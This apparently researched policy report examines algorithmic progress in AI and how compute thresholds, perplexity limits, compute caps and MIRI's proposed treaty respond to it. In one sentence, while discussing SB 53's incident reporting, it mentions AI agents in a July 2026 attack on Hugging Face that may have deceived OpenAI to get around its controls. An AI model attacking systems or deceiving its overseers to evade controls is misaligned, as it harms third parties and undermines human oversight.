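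Contestants seem to be running out of existing methods that are easy to borrow. Only one of the first 20 records used a new invention, compared with a third of the later ones. That first invention, Muon, began on a model with 124 million parameters. Two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, were trained with it within about a year, a very short lag for a method that started at such a small scale.

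AI agents share the credit for four of the 77 records. METR rated none of them as a deep idea. One agent did find that the code had been silently ignoring a setting for months, which the human contestants had missed. Four cases are too few to compare agents with people, and each had a human co-author. METR also warned in July 2026 that reports of AI contributions to such problems are biased towards successes.

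### How AI could shorten each part of the lag

The speedrun suggests that searching old literature is a promising use of AI, since most of the gain came from already published work. An AI system can read papers from every field, including the ones that specialists ignore. But such a search runs out of unused ideas, as the contestants' search did, so progress might come in a burst and then slow.

AI could also run far more small tests. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's very uncertain estimate that people spent about 16 hours on each 1% improvement in the speedrun, mostly on ideas that failed. At that rate, the 33-fold speed-up achieved by then would have taken about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work for one person. Each run uses little compute. The latest record run took 1.43 minutes on eight chips, or at most about 7×10^17 FLOP, so 1% of the compute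 of a 10^26 FLOP run would be enough for more than a million such runs.

However, a million tests on a tiny model would mostly find tricks for tiny models, and might reject a new idea like mixture of experts. An automated laboratory would need to test models of several sizes, and the larger tests use most of the compute. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's view that automated researchers are well suited to improving data, because they can train models on different data and see which performs best.

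Engineering the scale-up may be harder to automate. According to developers' own reports, summarised by Cunningham and colleagues, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem but solve few complex debugging problems. Fixing a failing training run on many thousands of chips is a debugging problem. If gw is right about OpenAI's two lost years, AI could also save the most time on this kind of work.

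The delay between discovery and large-scale use can't be shorter than the large training run. Imagine a method that goes unnoticed for twelve months, then needs six months of tests, six of engineering and four of training, a total of 28 months. If AI makes everything except the training ten times faster, the total falls to 6.4 months. If informed people can recognise the method's importance at the end of the tests, they then have 4.6 months of warning instead of ten.

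### When better algorithms have to wait for chips

Faster research could in principle feed on itself, since better methods produce better AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues model this loop in three steps:

1. Research effort, which combines people, AI labour and chips for experiments, produces more efficient algorithms.
2. More efficient algorithms raise AI capability, just as more training compute would.
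3. More capable AI adds to research effort.

Progress keeps accelerating without any growth in staff or chips if

r × s × p > 1

where r is the growth in algorithmic efficiency for a given growth in research effort, s is the number of points that capability gains on Epoch AI's index when efficiency grows by a factor of e, and p is the proportional rise in research effort for each extra point. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1. Past scaling gives an s of about 6.5. The loop is therefore self-sustaining only if p is above 1/6.5, or about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it at 9% since coding agents appeared.

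If algorithms become three times more efficient while the number of people and chips stays fixed, capability rises by 6.5 × ln(3), or 7.1 points. Research effort grows 9% per point, continuously compounded, to 1.9 times its previous level. But with r at 1, effort must triple for efficiency to triple again at the same pace, so progress slows. At the threshold, the same 7.1 points would triple effort, and progress would continue at the same pace. The inputs are rough, and p seems to have been rising, so Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out crossing the threshold soon.

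Progress can also stall if AI improves only some of the necessary processes. If two processes each account for half the cost of training and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper, the total falls to 55% of the original. Making it a hundred times cheaper brings the total to 50.5%. In the model, this is a growth spurt, because the total can't fall below half until something improves the other process.

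Another difficulty is that the second step assumes an efficiency gain is the same at every scale. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the results of Gundlach and colleagues contradict this. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a scale-dependent method, with a gain of 1.1× at 10^20 FLOP and 4× at 10^25 FLOP. Three such methods, if their gains multiplied, would give a developer a gain of 1.3× at the smaller scale and 64× at the larger one. In the extreme case, a method adds nothing until there is enough training compute to use it, and AI researchers could invent any number of such methods without making progress.

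Davidson expects the effect on the feedback loop to be small. Companies probably measure progress by comparing successive models, and compute grows only a few times between them. In another invented example, a new model trained with 3×10^25 FLOP performs as well as last year's algorithms would have with 10^26, a gain of 3.3×. With compute held at last year's 10^25, the gain is 2.5×. Using the smaller gain would lower r by about a quarter and raise the threshold for p from 15% to about 20%. The correction would be larger if the next important methods depended on scale as much as the transformer did.

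Methods that need more compute would be relatively good for early warning. Suppose a method becomes useful only at 5×10^26 FLOP, and the largest training run so far used 10^26. Runs would reach that size in one year if compute grows fivefold a year, or in about four years if growth slows to 1.5 times a year. Outsiders who knew of the method could estimate the date from the supply of chips, but a company that had found it with its own AI researchers would have little reason to tell them.

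### Are lags really shrinking?

The lag seems to have fallen steeply across the cases so far, from 23 years for convolutional networks to about five for the transformer, three for reasoning models and one for Muon. Much of this decline could be an illusion, since a method from 2022 can't yet have a lag of 23 years. The lags also have different end points, and adoption in a large model is a much lower bar than the release of ChatGPT.

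The time between a convincing demonstration and a large training run, the part of the lag that provides most of the warning, has probably become shorter. Reasoning models and Muon both went from one to the other in about a year or less, because developers already had the chips and were looking for ways to use them.

There is no comparable evidence about how long ideas go unnoticed. AI could even lengthen the average lag between discovery and dangerous use while giving outsiders less warning. If an AI system finds a neglected method from 1990 and a company uses it to train a dangerous model in 2027, the recorded lag is 37 years, but outsiders may have had only a few months to react.

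A fairer comparison would count how many promising methods published in 2015, and how many published in 2021, reached a leading model within five years. Outsiders could make this comparison only for models whose designs are public.

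## Laws triggered by large amounts of training compute

Governments can't police discoveries that need little compute. One H100 chip, at about 10^15 operations a second, could repeat all the experiments in the 2017 transformer paper in roughly eleven hours without anyone else knowing. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would keep about 13,000 of these chips busy for three months at full speed. That requires a large data centre and hundreds of millions of dollars, which are hard to hide from chip suppliers and power companies. Some laws therefore take effect when a developer scales a method up. They set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply, whichever method the developer uses and whoever discovered it.

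According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 contained the first training-compute threshold to take effect. President Trump later revoked the order. The thresholds that matter now are in Europe, California and New York.

### The thresholds at the end of 2026

The EU's AI Act has the lowest threshold. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "high-impact capabilities", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if it judges the model equally capable. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that a model will cross it, so notice can come before training ends. The developer must also test the model, reduce systemic risks, report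 serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when it gained powers to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later, the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

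California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the AGORA database's copy of the law, sets the threshold at 10^26 training operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Every developer above it must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents. Developers with revenues of more than $500 million a year must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and every three months send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

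New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same threshold and revenue test as California's law but a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Governor Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 to align it with that law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that the amendments cut the maximum fines by 90%.

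| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold (FLOP) | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Status at the end of 2026 | In force, with fines since August | In force | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Revenue test for the heavier duties | None | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

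The American fines are small compared with the cost of a $500 million training run, and the revenue test exempts a start-up that raises enough money for such a run but has little revenue. The incident rules are also narrow. In California, an incident generally has to involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face caused no known injuries, so OpenAI probably had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls and clearly raised the risk of catastrophe.

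The quarterly summaries may be more useful for early warning, because a company can use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it. But the state keeps the summaries confidential, so they help a few officials, but not the public, recognize the danger sooner.

### How many models the thresholds will cover

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the number of models above each threshold in three steps:

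1. Project the total compute used for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year.
2. Assign 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models and to experiments.
3. Divide the training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, and count the models.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% interval |
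|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The number of new models above a fixed threshold rises every year. In past data, each tenfold range of model sizes received about ten times as much total compute as the range below it, so each range contained roughly the same number of models. Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run. While the largest run is 10^26 FLOP, the EU's threshold covers only that top range. Once the largest run reaches 10^27 FLOP, the threshold covers two ranges, or about 30 models a year.

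The forecast could be too low because the database it uses lists only notable models. It could also overcount regulated models, since the EU doesn't regulate models that aren't available there.

*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the EU's threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. France and Germany have pushed to raise it to spare local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and creating a procedure for developers to contest the classification.

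### How better algorithms erode a threshold

Better algorithms create the opposite problem. A threshold counts operations, so as methods improve, developers can build more and more capable models without crossing it. If the compute needed for some capability falls by a factor of g each year, the time it takes to fall by a factor of F is

t = ln(F) / ln(g)

At 3× a year, a capability needs a tenth of the original compute after ln(10) / ln(3), or about 2.1 years. At 60× a year, it takes about seven months. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a run of 10^27 FLOP:

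| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time until a run below 10^26 is enough | Time until a run below 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 25 months | 50 months |
| 6× | 15 months | 31 months |
| 20× | 9 months | 18 months |
| 60× | 7 months | 13 months |

A regulator has to lower the threshold to keep covering models with this capability, but raise it to keep the list of regulated models short. No fixed threshold can do both for long, and the higher EU threshold that France and Germany want would leave capable models unregulated sooner.

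### The interval for defence

The threshold still covers the first model with the capability if that model comes from a large training run. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why it usually will. Cheaper training lets more people reach a given capability (the access effect) and lets everyone get more capability from the same budget (the performance effect). The developers with the largest budgets therefore reach each new capability first, and others follow as the price falls.

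The price of training a model to a given level of performance has fallen quickly. Training a program to recognise 93% of ImageNet pictures cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the price fell by a factor of 3.8 a year. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later Mosaic offered the same performance for about a tenth of that. Both drops reflect cheaper hardware as well as better algorithms.

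Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use the time before followers catch up to share information about new dangers with governments, and to detect attacks by people with weaker models using their own more capable ones. The length of this period depends on the gap in budgets and on how fast algorithms improve. If a follower has a hundredth of the leader's budget and a dollar buys twice as many operations every two years, the follower can match the leader's result after 3.2 years if algorithms improve 3× a year, or after 16 or 17 months if they improve 20× a year.

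In this simple model, people can use only the AI systems they train themselves, and everyone has the same algorithms. In practice, the interval ends the day a company publishes its system's weights or a thief copies them, and it lasts longer if the leader keeps a method secret. Developers also don't always notice what their own systems can do, so some of the interval can pass before anybody starts on a defence.

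The leader's advantage hardly helps against some dangers. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a somewhat weaker model. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) argue mathematically that developers on a small fixed budget eventually catch up on measures of performance that have a ceiling, such as a test score that can't exceed 100%, but that the leader may stay ahead indefinitely on measures without one, such as the length of task a model can complete.

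A small difference in error rate can greatly change how often a model completes a long task. As a hypothetical example, suppose the leader's model makes a mistake in 0.2% of steps and the follower's in 0.4%. The two are almost equally good on a single step, but in a 500-step cyberattack that any mistake would ruin, the leader's model succeeds 37% of the time and the follower's 13%. A defender with the better model could therefore keep a real advantage in hacking for years. By contrast, a better model adds little to instructions for making a known pathogen once they are correct.

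### Is catch-up progress 3× or 60× a year?

Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to match a capability that someone has already reached. It is the right rate for judging how soon followers will match that capability with too little compute to trigger the law. It can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers can imitate the leader.

The usual figure of about 3× comes from Anson Ho's 2024 study, which covers only pretraining and stops in 2023. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability and assumed that

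capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, whose members differ mainly in size, and got an average of 0.168. The yearly saving is then e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6×. Using only the Llama 2 family gives 4× and using only Llama 3.1 gives 20×, so the answer depends heavily on a dozen models, and the full range is 1× to 50×. The formula also treats the saving as the same at every scale, which Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test.

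A much higher estimate came out on 24 December 2025 from MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Its analysis covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the later stages of training:

1. Choose a score on an index that averages ten benchmarks.
2. Find the first model to reach that score, then each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before.
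3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of their training compute over time. The slope gives the yearly saving.
4. Repeat this for other scores and combine the results.

A weighted average gives 57×, which MIRI rounds to 60×, and the median is 16×. Individual results range from 2× to 30,000×, depending on the score.

One critic objected that inefficient models inflate the estimate. The developers of Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 probably made up for weaker algorithms by using a lot of compute. When a model like that is the first to reach some score, better-run companies soon match it with far less compute, and the drop looks like rapid algorithmic progress. In the analysis, Grok 3 was the first model to score 45, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with much less estimated compute, but algorithms did not improve that much in a week.

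The analyst then removed both models and got an average of 44×, with the median still at 16×. Estimates at several score levels that neither model affects were also 16× to 26×. The critic accepted that the two models did not explain the result, but argued that it was still too high because developers increasingly train for the benchmarks and because the analysis ignores that reasoning models get some of their score from using more compute per answer. When asked to predict the saving over the following year at one particular score, the analyst and the critic gave similar figures of 20× and about 13×.

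So 60× and 3× are both hard to defend. MIRI's best guess was 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. Fogelson and colleagues note that cheap open models have often matched expensive proprietary ones in less than a year, which also suggests fast catch-up, although some of those developers had large budgets too. The compute needed for dangerous abilities could also fall at a different rate from the compute needed for a given test score. If the compute needed for a capability falls 10× to 20× a year, and the first training run to reach it used ten times the threshold, developers will be able to reach it below the threshold after nine to twelve months.

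### If danger needs little compute from the start

All of this assumes that the first dangerous model will come from a large training run, but some dangerous models might not. The protein predictor AlphaFold took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, a hundred-thousandth of the EU's threshold, and Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools could help people develop biological weapons. California's law would miss a specialised biological model however much compute it took, because the law covers only models trained on broad data and designed for general use. California's legislature acknowledged in the law that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks, which may require further legislation.

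In his 2025 "Foom & Doom" posts, Steven Byrnes argues that the most dangerous AI will come from an undiscovered method that learns more like the human brain than today's language models do. He expects it to need very little training compute, and he cites the brain as evidence that such a method can exist. Training this kind of AI could fall below the legal thresholds. If a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, a common but very uncertain guess, then thirty years of learning takes about 10^24 operations, which is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. This rough calculation leaves out whatever evolution built into the brain before learning starts.

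If Byrnes is right, the scale-up that triggers these laws might never happen. A small group could go from an obscure experiment to a dangerous system on ordinary hardware, and the compute threshold would give no extra warning. Pilz and colleagues' argument would also fail, because the largest developers would no longer be the most likely to build such a system first.

The evidence so far goes against his view, because the methods with the largest measured gains had their main effects only after developers scaled them up. But all of these methods are neural networks that suited the available chips, and researchers with large budgets have little reason to look for methods that don't need them. The record is therefore good evidence that the next dangerous capability will come from a large training run, but much weaker evidence about a method unlike any in use. A government that relies on compute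 thresholds is assuming that AI will remain the current type, which seems reasonable for the next few years but not as the basis for a permanent arrangement.

### Compute that training thresholds don't count

A model just below a threshold can make up for some missing training by reasoning longer about each question, and training thresholds don't count that computation. Toby Ord argued in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that rapid growth in compute at run time would "derail" the use of training thresholds.

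*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares the benchmark scores of many models by training compute and by the number of tokens they used. A model with a tenth of the training compute needs roughly 25 times as much computation at run time to score equally well. The gap is somewhat smaller in the paper's example, where models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to score 70% on a set of hard science questions, and models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million, 14 times as many.

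More computation per answer can make up for less training compute only up to a point. Scores level off after a certain number of tokens, and models with more training compute did better at every token budget. Ord worried that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might perform like one trained with 10^27. If each tenfold gap in training compute takes 25 times as much computation per answer to close, that would require about 16,000 times as much, and scores would probably stop rising long before then. Ruiloba Portilla, who did this work on a MIRI fellowship, concludes that training compute thresholds are weaker than before but still workable.

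But the price matters less to an attacker than to a company with millions of users. In an experiment mentioned in MIRI's analysis of catch-up progress, AI found working ways to break into software for about $24 each. At 25 times that price, each would cost $600, which a criminal could easily afford.

A model's reasoning at run time can also produce training data for the next model. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance on a standard set of tests has fallen by a factor of about 73 a year, so good worked solutions are becoming cheap to generate. California's definition counts the compute used for reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, but does not mention the compute another model used to write the training examples.

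### Lower thresholds and moving ones

A much lower threshold would leave more room for error. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* proposes prohibiting training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitoring those above 10^22, because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would take. Under these rules, GPT-3 would have needed approval and PaLM would have been illegal. Compute would be much harder to regulate at the lower threshold, because a single server with eight H100 chips can perform 10^22 operations in about two weeks at full speed, and many universities own one.

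The threshold could also rise with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning consider covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far, which would keep the number of newly covered models at around 15 a year. That suits a regulator with a small staff. But the existence of larger models in 2028 doesn't make a model that was dangerous in 2026 any safer. If the largest runs grow fivefold each year and algorithms become 20 times more efficient each year, the best unregulated model improves each year as if its developer had used 100 times more compute.

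A threshold meant to track a fixed level of capability would have to fall as algorithms improve. If efficiency rose 20× a year, California's threshold of 10^26 operations would drop to 5×10^24 after one year and 2.5×10^23 after two, which is less than GPT-3 used in 2020. Within a few years, the law would cover thousands of small developers.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions in SB 53. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Training compute satisfies both criteria well, which helps explain why lawmakers keep using it despite its faults.

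### Testing for the capability itself

Regulators could instead test for the dangerous capability directly. The companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, already use this approach in their safety policies. The forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) defines capability thresholds as specific abilities, such as giving clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen, that could pose an unacceptable risk unless the developer adds safeguards. These thresholds still work as algorithms improve, because a model with the ability crosses the threshold whether its training took 10^27 FLOP or 10^23. The tests also measure gains from longer reasoning if testers let the model reason for as long as an attacker would.

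Tests can reveal a capability only after a model has it, which is too late for a useful warning. They also miss things, as Anthropic's checks did before the 2026 break-ins.

Regulators can't thoroughly test thousands of models, so someone also has to choose which ones to test. Training compute works better for making that choice than for measuring danger. The laws already combine compute thresholds with capability assessments to some extent. The EU's threshold creates only a presumption about a model's capabilities, and California requires large developers above its compute threshold to set their own capability thresholds and test for them.

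### Limits set by perplexity

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The suggested measure is perplexity, which Jakub Pachocki had proposed the week before.

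A limit on perplexity avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold, which is that it doesn't account for more efficient algorithms. A company that doubles the efficiency of its algorithms gets a lower perplexity from the same chips, and so reaches the next limit sooner. Scaling laws also make perplexity fairly predictable, so a company could work out before a large run whether it would cross a limit, which it couldn't do with a capability test.

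Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He published Anthropic's figures on the same measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. OpenAI's models support the first criticism, since a limit on perplexity would have treated GPT-4o and the far more capable o3 alike.

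A company could easily game a perplexity limit by leaving text similar to the test text out of its training data. This would worsen the measured perplexity but do little harm to the model's other abilities. An inspector could catch this by testing on many kinds of fresh text, but would need access to the base model, as it was before reinforcement learning, and companies rarely share that.

The proposal is also for an agreement among leading companies. It could slow the first arrival of a dangerous capability, but it would not bind a developer who reached the same perplexity two years later at a hundredth of the cost.

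## Attempts to limit the discoveries themselves

Compute thresholds take effect only when a developer scales up a method. To act sooner, a government would have to influence the small experiments in which researchers find new methods. It could limit the computing power available for those experiments, or restrict the research and its publication directly.

### How much compute the discoveries took

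A compute cap limits the operations or hardware that a developer or researcher may use. To see how caps would have affected past discoveries, Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, added up the operations in each original paper's experiments, and noted the capacity of the hardware. Nine took a negligible number of operations. Most of these are faster ways to do the same calculation, so a few training steps are enough to test them, though often on many chips at once.

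A cap at GPT-2's training compute (1.9×10^21 FLOP) would still have allowed about half of the innovations, and so would a cap of eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But the share under the GPT-2 cap fell steeply over time, as a count from Barnett's full list shows:

| Published | Innovations | Within GPT-2's training compute |
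|---|---|---|
| Before 2023 | 22 | 17 |
| 2023 | 6 | 4 |
| 2024 | 8 | 0 |

Excluding the nine negligible cases, compute per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). The computing power a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips explain little of the increase. If the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP, and Barnett thinks even a cap at that level might slow progress. But researchers tend to use whatever compute they have, so the trend doesn't prove that newer ideas need more of it.

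The two kinds of cap block different ideas. A cap on operations would have stopped DeepMind's correction of the 2020 scaling laws, which took about 10^23 FLOP. A cap on hardware would mostly have stopped methods for spreading one training run over many chips, such as one tested on the equivalent of 400 H100s. Only about 14 of the 36 innovations fit under both caps. But without a cap on operations, researchers can get around a hardware cap by running fewer chips for longer. Eight H100s at full speed perform 2.5×10^23 operations in a year, more than all but one of the listed papers used.

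Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments and the later tests, often by other people, that show whether an idea still works in a large model. Including them would make the caps look more restrictive. But researchers under a cap would run smaller tests and abandon bad ideas sooner, so a cap might block fewer ideas than the list suggests. The list also excludes post-training methods, such as the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models, and anything companies keep secret.

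### What a cap would hide

Barnett's result is compatible with the finding of Gundlach and colleagues that most of the gain from better algorithms appears only at large scale. Barnett measured the compute that inventors used, while Gundlach and colleagues measured how the benefit changes with the compute a developer has. Under a compute cap, developers can therefore still invent an algorithm without being able to see how valuable it would be at larger scale.

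What researchers can discover under a compute cap depends on its level. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 29-fold advantage for the transformer over the LSTM in runs of at most about 2×10^17 FLOP, so researchers limited to GPT-2's compute would still have known that the transformer was much better, though not what a very large one could do. GPT-3, which surprised researchers by learning new tasks from a few examples, took about 165 times as much compute as the cap allows. Reasoning models would probably not have appeared either, because the method used to train them works only on a base model that already solves some of the training problems.

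A cap on compute lengthens the time to recognition, but the extra years give little warning. Suppose governments had capped everyone at GPT-2's compute from 2017 to 2027 and then lifted the cap. A company that already had the chips could have trained a transformer the size of GPT-4 within months, using 11,000 times GPT-2's compute. The transformer's total lag would be ten years, but nobody would have had good evidence of the danger until the last few months. If the cap were permanent, nobody would train the dangerous model, so the lack of warning wouldn't matter.

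A cap could also change what researchers look for. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the field may have found so many methods that favour large scale because it was scaling up. Barnett thinks strict caps could push researchers towards methods that need little compute. Sanderson and colleagues still expect hardware limits to slow progress, because the largest gains seem to need large tests. But they think automated search could be especially good at finding methods that work at any scale. The worst result for a government would be a dangerous method that needs too little compute for any threshold to cover it.

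### MIRI's proposed agreement

Barnett's colleagues at MIRI have drafted a treaty that would restrict research as well as compute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the United States and China lead it and that other countries join later. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until they can do so safely, which might take decades.

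The treaty's compute rules would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of those above 10^22. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the treaty would also ban using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further. Owners of more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, would have to move them to monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At a realistic speed, they would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

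An unmonitored cluster could therefore be twice as large as the eight H100s that Barnett found sufficient for about half of past innovations. This is one reason the treaty also restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop
- methods for training across scattered chips, or for evading the compute limits
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
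- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to prohibit. Countries could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

Checking compliance with limits on research would be harder than counting chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms. Some focus on people, including interviews with researchers, auditors inside companies, and rewards for whistleblowers like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. These are feasible partly because they would need to cover relatively few people, probably thousands or tens of thousands.

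Other mechanisms are aimed at chips. Among these, Scher considers it especially valuable to have inspectors review the code of every training run on a monitored cluster for unpublished methods. A secret group could still invent a method on a few chips, but could not scale it up on a large monitored cluster without revealing it. Anyone working on a scale-dependent innovation is easier to find, because confirming its value takes more chips.

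### The case for restricting research

The compute limits would not stay effective for long without the research restrictions. The ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of what the largest runs now use. Better algorithms would let a run below that threshold match today's largest in about four years if efficiency improved 3× a year, or in eighteen months at 20× a year. Scher and colleagues also worry about jumps like the transformer, which could come with little warning, and about entirely different approaches that need far less compute.

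Governments could instead keep lowering the limit, as Anthony Aguirre proposes in *Keep the Future Human* (2023). But any threshold that falls as algorithms improve would soon cover many small developers.

Algorithmic progress is also hard to undo. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) reviews fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. Governments can't make people forget a published method, though they can track down chips after a change of policy, at great expense.

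The case for these limits depends on how dangerous superintelligence would be. MIRI thinks catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds it with present methods, and Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the treaty. Someone who thinks the danger is far smaller, or that safety research will solve the problem in time, has little reason to accept such a burdensome policy.

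### Objections

Enforcement is the most obvious difficulty. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s in the world and names secret data centres as the hardest problem. Interviews and whistleblowers also become less useful as AI systems take over research, because an AI system has no colleagues to report it and is easy to copy.

The law could work without catching everyone. Scher guesses that making the research a crime would cut effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level. If progress were proportional to effort, a cut to 10% would reduce a yearly gain of 3× to 3^0.1, or 1.12×. Closing the hundredfold gap would then take about 42 years instead of four. If the yearly gain were 20× before the ban, closing the gap would take about 15 years. These figures probably overstate the delay, because the remaining researchers would concentrate on the best ideas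 and could use AI to replace the people who left.

Another objection is that such limits would restrict scientific freedom. The nearest precedent is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. Courts have not settled whether this is constitutional, because in 1979 the government dropped its case against a magazine that planned to describe the hydrogen bomb. Scher also warns that governments could misuse the monitoring for political repression.

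Officials would often have to classify research before anyone knew where it led. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, presented a better method for translation. A careful reviewer at the time might well have allowed it as a specific application of the permitted kind. A rule strict enough to stop it would also have stopped a lot of harmless work.

The treaty would also delay the benefits of better AI, possibly for decades. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised ones for medicine and science, so the loss would be smaller than under a complete ban. Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty has drawbacks and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

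Finally, progress could build up during the halt and then be used all at once. A country can leave the treaty with twelve months' notice. During that year it would have to cooperate with steps to remove its means of building superintelligence, but if it refused, it might keep its chips. If it had also done secret research, it could scale up several years of new methods together. The research ban reduces this danger because fewer methods would have accumulated, but a compute cap without the ban makes it worse. Scher and colleagues considered having countries destroy their AI chips, which might lengthen the time a defector needs to a decade or more, but they preferred to keep the chips for safe uses.

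### Physicists and fission

In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Within weeks, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split. The experiment was small and cheap. The first atomic bomb exploded six years and seven months later, in July 1945.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, saw almost at once that if each fission released more than one neutron, a chain reaction was possible, and perhaps a bomb. In February 1939 he asked other physicists not to publish measurements of these neutrons. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, in March and April, and that one group's refusal was enough to defeat the plan. Within days of the April paper, physicists in Germany wrote to their government about the military possibilities.

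Secrecy worked better in 1940, after the war had begun. American physicists arranged for journals to hold back papers on uranium, and Enrico Fermi withheld measurements showing that pure graphite could slow neutrons in a reactor. German physicists tested impure graphite, rejected it and relied on scarce heavy water, which may have slowed their project. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on fission, concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin.

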